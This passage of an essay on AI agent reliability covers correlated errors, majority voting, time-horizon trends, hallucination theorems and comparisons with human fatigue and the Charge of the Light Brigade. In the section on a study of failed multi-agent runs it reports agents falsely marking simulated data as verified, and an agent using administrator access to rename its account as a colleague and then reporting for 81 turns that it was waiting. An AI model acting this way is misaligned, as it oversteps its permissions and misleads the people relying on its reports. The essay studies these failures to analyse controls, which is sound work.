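The same formula shows how much MAKER depends on independent errors. With *p* at 0.99 and unlimited votes, a correlation of 0.2 would leave about 0.1 wrong moves in the whole puzzle, 0.3 would leave 11, and 0.6 about 1,400. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses the loss as an effective number of voters, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is here the correlation between the votes themselves. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters give a result about as steady as ten independent ones. Under the paper's theorem, the real danger comes from cases where the shared part pushes most voters to the wrong side. If there are no such cases, correlation only slows the vote down.

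Voting cannot correct an error that a model repeats in every sample, and exam questions do produce such errors. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), five leading models of 2025 answered 77 questions from the American law school entrance test five times each. All five of GPT-5's answers matched on 97.4% of the questions, and its score was 97.4% with or without a vote. The few errors that such models made appeared in all five samples. Voting can also lower accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares single answers with majority votes over 64 samples on graduate-level science problems. It reports that for small models the vote lowered expected accuracy on most of the problems, namely those where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

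*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) seems to find the opposite for olympiad mathematics, but its estimates contain no information about the model. The paper estimates the correlation between repeated attempts at the same problem, leaving out problems where all attempts were right or all were wrong, and all 19 estimates are negative. For *N* attempts, the estimator gives −1/(*N* − 1) whatever the mixture of right and wrong answers. That is −0.5 for three attempts and −0.143 for eight, which are the values in the paper. The estimator measures each attempt against the success rate on that same problem, so it doesn't take into account that on some problems nearly every attempt fails.

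Nitarach's scores are more useful. With eight attempts per problem and a majority vote, gpt-oss-120b solved an average of 39.3 of 50 problems. Assigning other strategies, such as working backwards, to some of the attempts gave scores between 38 and 40. The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31.0 with the same number of attempts, so using the better model helped far more than varying the strategies. According to the competition's hosts, at least one of 20 attempts by the larger model was right on about 45.5 problems, so some right answers lose the vote. A program that tested the candidate answers against the problem's conditions might recover them.

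Using models from different companies reduces the overlap in their errors but doesn't remove it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

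In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

A method that picks among several models' answers can't score higher than the share of questions that at least one of the models gets right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this limit for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with the roughly 2% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Because there were only 17 such problems, the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a problem with a faulty answer key would also count as a shared failure. Reaching this limit is also hard. On a mix of easier tests,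 Chen tried four programs that chose a model for each question, and none did reliably better than always using the best model. The limit doesn't apply to an agent that runs a test or looks something up, because it may then produce an answer that none of the models gave.

### The case that the problem will pass

METR's time horizons are the main evidence that agents are quickly becoming more reliable. Its table *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025). Under Ord's half-life model, the failure rate fell about 90-fold between the first and last of these models.

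The growth has also sped up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites the usual figure, a doubling every seven months since 2019. In METR's January table, the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. That month METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

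The newest figures are the least certain. METR warns that its present tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks also have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, so the trend is weak evidence of how agents handle vague orders. If the failure rate is constant, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person up to about 14 minutes. If the rate falls during a task, as Hamilton's fitted curves suggest, the 99% horizon would be even shorter.

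Changes to the harness can remove some failures without a better model. Restoring a user's rules after each summary ended the violations in Chen's compaction experiments, and fixing the order in which numbers are added made a model's answers to the same prompt identical. MAKER is the most extreme example. It got a model that would almost certainly have failed within a few thousand moves through a million.

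Many agent errors also don't lead to failure. *MASIF* (2026) catalogues intermediate errors in multi-agent systems and reports that the agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and found a way around it in 14.3%. Many of the others did no harm, for instance because a tool tried again. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) includes the compounding formula in its model of agents that delegate work, and lists it among the model's limitations. The formula counts any wrong item as total failure, which is too harsh for a long text, where one wrong fact usually does little damage.

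### The case for a lasting limit

The best-known argument for a limit comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who has made it in talks since 2023. He applies the compounding formula to tokens instead of steps. Each token has some chance of taking the text out of the set of acceptable answers, so a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. He concludes that models that generate text one token at a time can't be made reliable and that AI needs a different design.

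The argument relies on a formula that assumes a model never recovers from an error, but reasoning models sometimes do recover within a reply. MAKER addresses the argument without self-correction, using votes to catch a wrong move before it reaches the next call.

LeCun is right that per-step reliability never quite reaches one when the software picks tokens at random. A model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which is never zero, so every wrong token has some chance of being picked. Von Neumann's result shows why the whole system can still be reliable. Machines can tolerate a small error rate if the errors are nearly independent and something can tell a good result from a bad one. Computer memory, for example, occasionally loses single bits, and computers store extra bits that let them restore the lost ones. But language models' errors on hard questions are often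 not independent, and a vague order gives no clear way to tell whether the result is good.

Other arguments are theorems, such as the one in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, which uses a method from the theory of computation. The proof numbers all possible language models and all questions, then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the reply of the model with the same number. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. The proof works for any computer program, but its questions are designed only to defeat particular programs, so it sets no lower limit on errors in ordinary work.

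Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved a more practical result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of such facts appear only once in the training text, a model that has been through only its first stage of training will get at least about a fifth of them wrong when asked. But the researchers don't consider these errors inevitable, because a model can reply that it doesn't know. They blame tests that give no credit for that reply, much as Ji and colleagues blame training for agents that guess at vague orders. An agent can also avoid such errors by looking up the facts.

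In *Hallucination Stations* (2025), Sikka and Sikka also point out that a model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, depending on its size and the length of its input. It therefore can't reliably do a job that needs more computation than it does while writing its reply. A short answer can't contain 1,048,575 moves, for example. But this limit applies to a single reply, and an agent can do more by making a million calls, as MAKER did, or by writing a program and running it.

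Models often stop well short of that limit. Petty et al. (2026) gave leading reasoning models a set of grammar rules and a string of symbols, and asked whether the rules could produce the string. More rules or a longer string make the problem harder by a known amount. The models did badly on the harder problems, and they wrote fewer reasoning tokens as the problems grew, switching from working through a procedure to guessing. Better training might change this behavior in future models, as it has changed other habits.

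### Where errors enter, and what would catch them

Voting like MAKER's can only remove slips that happen at a single step and that most other samples avoid. A November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues gives some evidence of how many real failures come from such slips. They took 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems from two public collections, most of them attempts to answer questions using web searches, files and code. Claude read each record in full and identified the earliest error whose effects carried through to the failure.

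The first error typically came about a fifth of the way through the run. In 42% of runs it was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In 26% an agent made up a fact or a result, and in 11% it misread or ignored something it had seen. In 13 runs the error was there at the start, mostly because a manager agent had passed on a garbled version of the task or a different task.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven. One verifying agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually an agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so it repeated the same loop in another form.

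For each run, Claude also judged which controls would have detected the error and been able to act on it:

| Control | Would have reached the error (% of runs) | Most direct control (runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the agent didn't use | 74 | 11 |
| Task, limits and success criteria fixed at the start | 67 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the real system before acting | 43 | 17 |
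| Rule for stopping a run that makes no progress | 40 | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38 | 20 |
| Human review | 33 | 0 |

These figures favour the engineering view in one respect, because in most runs the information needed to prevent the failure was already in the record. But an agent with that evidence in its input ignored it in most cases, and a judge running on the same model might do the same. Li and Hai found near-perfect correlations between samples of one model, which is a reason to expect this, although a judge with a fresh, short input would at least read the evidence without being influenced by the first agent's mistake.

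Returning an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and the agent would have repeated it. Voting on single steps has the same weakness, because every voter would follow the same faulty plan.

Some failures didn't come from the agents' judgement. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the data, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A plain text search found these cases, so the counts don't depend on Claude's reading.

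The rest of the study does, and Wang and colleagues have not yet had people check a sample. In a partial check on the runs where human labellers had marked the decisive mistake, Claude's choice of first error was within one step of it 59% of the time. All the runs were failures, so the study can't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence and succeed anyway. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place either, so the shares in the table are estimates of what might have helped.

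Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a run from another collection. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have left the account renamed. A limit set at the start, forbidding changes to user accounts, would have prevented the renaming.

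## Machine failings beside human ones

Armies dealt with tired lookouts and misread orders long before AI agents existed. Psychologists have measured how attention fades over time, and the generals who argued over the charge of the Light Brigade left letters giving their own versions of the order that led to it. This evidence is detailed enough to compare with the failings of agents.

### Lost sleep and long watches

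Soldiers short of sleep can still shoot accurately while getting worse at choosing whom to shoot. Smith and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 15 active-duty soldiers, who averaged 7.7 hours of sleep before the experiment and then had two hours a night. According to the systematic review *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, one such night made them worse at telling friends from foes in a mentally demanding shooting task. After two nights they also spotted fewer high-value targets, but their accuracy in hitting foes didn't change significantly. In another experiment the review covers, 16 conscripts did worse at a set of simultaneous tasks after about two hours of sleep than after eight.

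Longer sleep deprivation seems to affect shooting too. During Hell Week, a stage of US Navy SEAL training, severe sleep loss over 72 hours markedly reduced shooting accuracy and slowed reactions, according to the meta-analysis *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*. The trainees are also cold and physically exhausted, so sleep loss may not account for the whole effect.

People can also start to perform worse within an hour, without missing any sleep. In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had strong reason to concentrate, but they missed more signals as the watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force with an artificial clock, described in Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Volunteers watched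 a pointer move round a plain white surface in equal steps, one a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and they had to report each skip.

After the first half-hour the volunteers missed many more skips and did not improve for the rest of the session. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a survey of this research written with tank crews in mind, reports a loss of about 10% after 30 minutes and a slower decline over the rest of two hours. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, detections fell from about 85% of signals to about 75%. In the others, they started at around 70% and ended just above 50%.

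A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone call after an hour, encouraging the volunteers to try harder, also improved it sharply. But warning them in advance that the danger would be greater at a certain time had no effect, so the call probably helped more by interrupting them than by encouraging them.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Observers may get worse at telling a signal from the background, they may see it as well as ever but want to be surer before reporting it, or they may stop looking for a while. If they become more cautious, they should also raise fewer false alarms, and in many experiments they do. The effect is also less general than its reputation suggests. A report from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, notes that the evidence came almost entirely from simple tasks, and cites a critic who said that close simulations of radar and sonar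 search had never produced a decline of this form.

### The order at Balaclava

On 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, Russian troops captured a line of small forts and nine British guns on the heights near Balaclava. Lord Raglan, the British commander, was on high ground about a quarter of a mile behind his cavalry. He believed the Russians were taking the guns away and wanted the cavalry, under Lord Lucan, to stop them.

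Raglan's quartermaster-general, Richard Airey, signed the order. According to Lucan's speech in Hansard's *Report of the Battle of Balaklava*, Airey first gave it by word of mouth to his aide, Captain Louis Nolan, and wrote it down only as Nolan was turning his horse to leave. It told the cavalry that Lord Raglan wanted them to move forward quickly, follow the Russians and try to stop them from taking the guns away. Horse artillery might go with them, and French cavalry was on their left. The order ended with the word "Immediate."

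The order didn't identify the guns. In a letter printed in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, Lucan wrote a month later that he had objected to the attack and asked Nolan where to go and what to do, since "neither Enemy nor Guns were within Sight". Nolan pointed to the far end of the valley and replied, "There, my Lord, is your Enemy; there are your Guns." A massed Russian battery stood there, with more artillery along the sides of the valley. Lucan sent the Light Brigade towards it, and 260 of its 673 men were killed, wounded or captured.

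Nolan died at the start of the charge, so nobody could ask him what he had meant. The National Army Museum's *In Their Own Words* draws on his journal, in which he condemned Lucan for failing to attack at an earlier battle despite repeated orders. His contempt may explain why he answered a reasonable question so angrily, but not why he pointed at the wrong guns. Accounts also differ on what Lucan could see. According to the museum's page on the battle, the cavalry commanders could see only one Russian battery, at the end of the valley. If so, only those guns would have seemed to fit the order, and Nolan's gesture would have confirmed the mistake.

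Raglan blamed Lucan. In a letter printed in Hansard, he explained that he had meant the order to repeat an earlier one, which told the cavalry to take any opportunity to recover the heights. Anyone who connected the two would have looked for the guns on the heights. Raglan also pointed out that the order didn't contain the word "attack". Lucan had taken it as a new order and insisted that nobody had told him the two were connected.

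Lucan and Raglan could not even agree on the text of the earlier order. In Lucan's original, a full stop separated the statement that infantry "have been ordered" from the sentence "Advance on two fronts." Raglan's version had no full stop there, which meant the infantry had been ordered to advance on two fronts. Lucan allowed that the mistake might have been in the copy he had given Raglan.

Several of the agents' failings have a counterpart here. Airey's order left out the target, as UnderSpecBench's vaguest tasks do. Raglan wrote as if Lucan could see what he saw, much as Cognition's manager agents briefed other agents as if those agents had the same information. Raglan also meant the order as a continuation of another one, but Lucan didn't know the two were connected. Unlike most agents given vague orders, Lucan asked what it meant, but the messenger confidently gave him a wrong answer.

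Identical copies would have solved only part of this. A copy of Raglan in Lucan's place would have had no quarrel with Nolan and might have guessed more easily what Raglan meant, but it would still have been in the valley, unable to see the guns.

### The failings compared

The table compares the human failings with four of the agents' failings. "Restart" means replacing the model's accumulated history with a new, short input.

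| Failing | Cause | Cured by rest or a restart? | Shared by others? | Noticed at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier short of sleep | Too little sleep | Yes, by sleep | Comrades on the same schedule, to different degrees | Partly, but people often underestimate the loss |
| Observer on a long watch | Disputed: weaker perception, more caution or lapses of attention | Yes, by a half-hour break | Most people, to different degrees | Seldom, because a missed signal goes unseen |
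| Lucan's misread order | Unnamed target, poor view, wrong gesture | No | Probably many officers in his position | He had doubts and asked |
| Agent with a long input | Amount and kind of text | Often, but it loses what it learned | Copies with the same input | Sometimes, as doubt in its reasoning |
| Agent building on an early mistake | A wrong belief that stays in the history | Yes, unless the belief is also in its notes or files | Copies with the same history | Seldom, even with contrary evidence in the history |
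| Agent whose summary lost a rule | An omission by the model that wrote the summary | No, unless the harness restores the rule | Copies working from the same summary | No, because nothing in the input points to the rule |
| Agent with a vague order | A missing target, fact or limit | No | Often, since copies tend to favour the same reading | Sometimes for a missing target, rarely for a missing limit |

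Misread orders have much the same cause in people and machines, because in both cases the receiver lacks something the sender knows. Rest would not have given a cavalry commander the missing information, and restarting an agent does not supply it either. Tiredness and context rot have less in common. Both lower performance during long work, but tiredness comes from the worker's body and context rot comes from the text in the model's context.

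### What a restart removes

A soldier wakes from sleep thinking more clearly, and he still remembers where the enemy was yesterday and what his sergeant told him. But sleep takes hours, and an army can't always spare them. A harness can replace an agent's history in the time it takes to make one call, which cures context rot but also removes whatever the agent had found out.

Deleting old history stopped most of Xia and colleagues' search agents from giving up, but it left many more runs unfinished. Summaries and notes keep some of the history, but the agents in Liu's chains still lost a good part of what a single agent learned.

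Restarts are therefore most useful for work that needs little memory. Watching Mackworth's clock is an extreme case, since an observer needs only the pointer's last few positions to notice a skip. A harness could check each movement in a separate model call, with inputs of the same short length, as MAKER did with its million moves. The model might be bad at the task, but it would not get worse during the watch.

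A commander on campaign has to remember which bridge is down, which report proved false and which unit has gone two nights without sleep. Much of this information seems unimportant when it arrives, so a summary might leave it out.

Neither sleep nor a restart undoes damage already done. The Light Brigade's losses were permanent, and so are an agent's deletions unless someone has kept a backup. A restart may even make matters worse, because without its history the agent may have no record that it caused the damage, whereas Lucan could explain his decision to Parliament.

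### One weakness in every copy

Sleep loss affects some people much more than others, so a sergeant can pair an alert soldier with a drowsy one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tired sentry has a 20% chance of missing an intruder. If three sentries' lapses are independent, all three will miss the intruder 0.8% of the time. Three copies of a model with the same input and perfectly repeatable software will either all see the intruder or all miss it, so if the model misses 20% of intruders, the team does too. Copies that vary a little would do little better, because their errors on the same case are still closely correlated, as Li and Hai found.

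Tired soldiers' failures aren't fully independent either, because everyone in a unit that marches all night will be slow the next morning. Armies deal with this by keeping some units in reserve and splitting the night into watches. An operator can similarly start copies of an agent at different times or give them different parts of the record, so that their inputs don't all grow long together. The copies will still share any weakness in their weights.

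All copies share the weakness, so one repair can cover them all. If a company's harness restores the user's rules after each summary, as Chen's did, it protects every agent that uses it from the next call onwards, whereas a sergeant has to train each recruit individually.

Human organisations can also correct for a weakness in everyone at once by changing a procedure. Mackworth's results led to much shorter duty periods for radar operators, and a rule about shifts applies to the whole roster. But such a rule only works around the weakness, because every new observer's attention still fades, and the service has to enforce the rule even when it is short of staff. Most changes to a harness are also workarounds. Retraining a model can reduce the weakness itself, and every copy of the new model has the improvement.

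A bad change reaches every copy just as fast. If a company had switched on the note-keeping feature from Khanal and colleagues' tests for all its agents at once, every one of them might have become worse at long tasks. An army can limit the harm from a new drill by trying it in one battalion first, and a company can do the same by running the old and new harness side by side on the same tasks.

### Whether "fatigue" is the right word

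International aviation rules define fatigue as a physiological state caused by lost sleep, long wakefulness, the body clock or workload. No language model can be fatigued in this sense. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which tests how models respond to rare faults, borrows a hypothesis from research on human watch-keeping but rejects any claim that the mechanism is the same. It states that vigilance decrement has "no obvious analogue in a stateless next-token predictor", meaning a model that keeps nothing from one call to the next.

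Calling an agent tired can also suggest the wrong remedy. A manager might pause it overnight, but an agent that resumes with the same history is in the same condition. Encouraging messages did almost nothing for Xia and colleagues' search agents, although the similar telephone call helped Mackworth's volunteers.

Some researchers use the word anyway and define it by what they can measure. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, call the gradual decline of a model's output during long generation "cognitive fatigue" and treat it as a measure of risk, not a feeling. Their Fatigue Index combines three signals at each token *t*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

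FI = 0.40 *A* + 0.35 *E* + 0.25 *D*

*A* rises as the model gives less attention to the original prompt. *E* rises as its uncertainty about the next token moves above or below a normal range. *D* rises as the numbers inside the model move away from their values at the end of the prompt. Across nine models with between 1 and 13 billion weights, the index separated degraded output from good output with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its correlation with repetition was 0.94, but this is less impressive than it looks, because a model that repeats itself usually has very low uncertainty about the next token, which *E* already measures.

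Software can therefore sometimes detect a decline that the model gives no sign of. *Chatsparent* (2026) turns the same three signals into a gauge that users can watch while the model writes, and can intervene when the signals worsen. No gauge this direct exists for a human sentry. But the index requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give customers, and Marwah and colleagues did not test it on models as large as those behind leading agents.

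The best defence of the comparison is that it concerns the effects of these failings on an organisation. A general planning an attack needs to know how many reports will be late or wrong, and whether the cause is a sleepy clerk or an overlong input makes little difference to the plan. Clausewitz counted fog and rain as friction, though neither has an inner state. Research on human vigilance gives this defence some support, since psychologists spent decades measuring how attention declines during long tasks, and learned to reduce the decline with breaks, without agreeing on its cause.

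The defence works for deciding how much slack to leave in a plan, but anyone who has to repair the failing needs to know its cause. In *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026), for example, agents worked without interruption for up to six hours on 75 machine-learning tasks. In all six set-ups, their replies were 29.8% to 45.0% shorter between hours three and five than in the first two hours. This resembles a worker tiring towards the end of a shift, but the work left late in a project may simply need less writing. The figures also don't measure the quality of the replies, and runs that finished early drop out of the later figures.

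Context rot depends on how much text an agent has accumulated, not how long it has been running. An agent that reads long files may fill its context window within minutes, while one that spends three hours waiting for a program to finish adds hardly anything to its history. Replacing an agent every three hours because its shorter replies look like tiredness would therefore be poorly timed.
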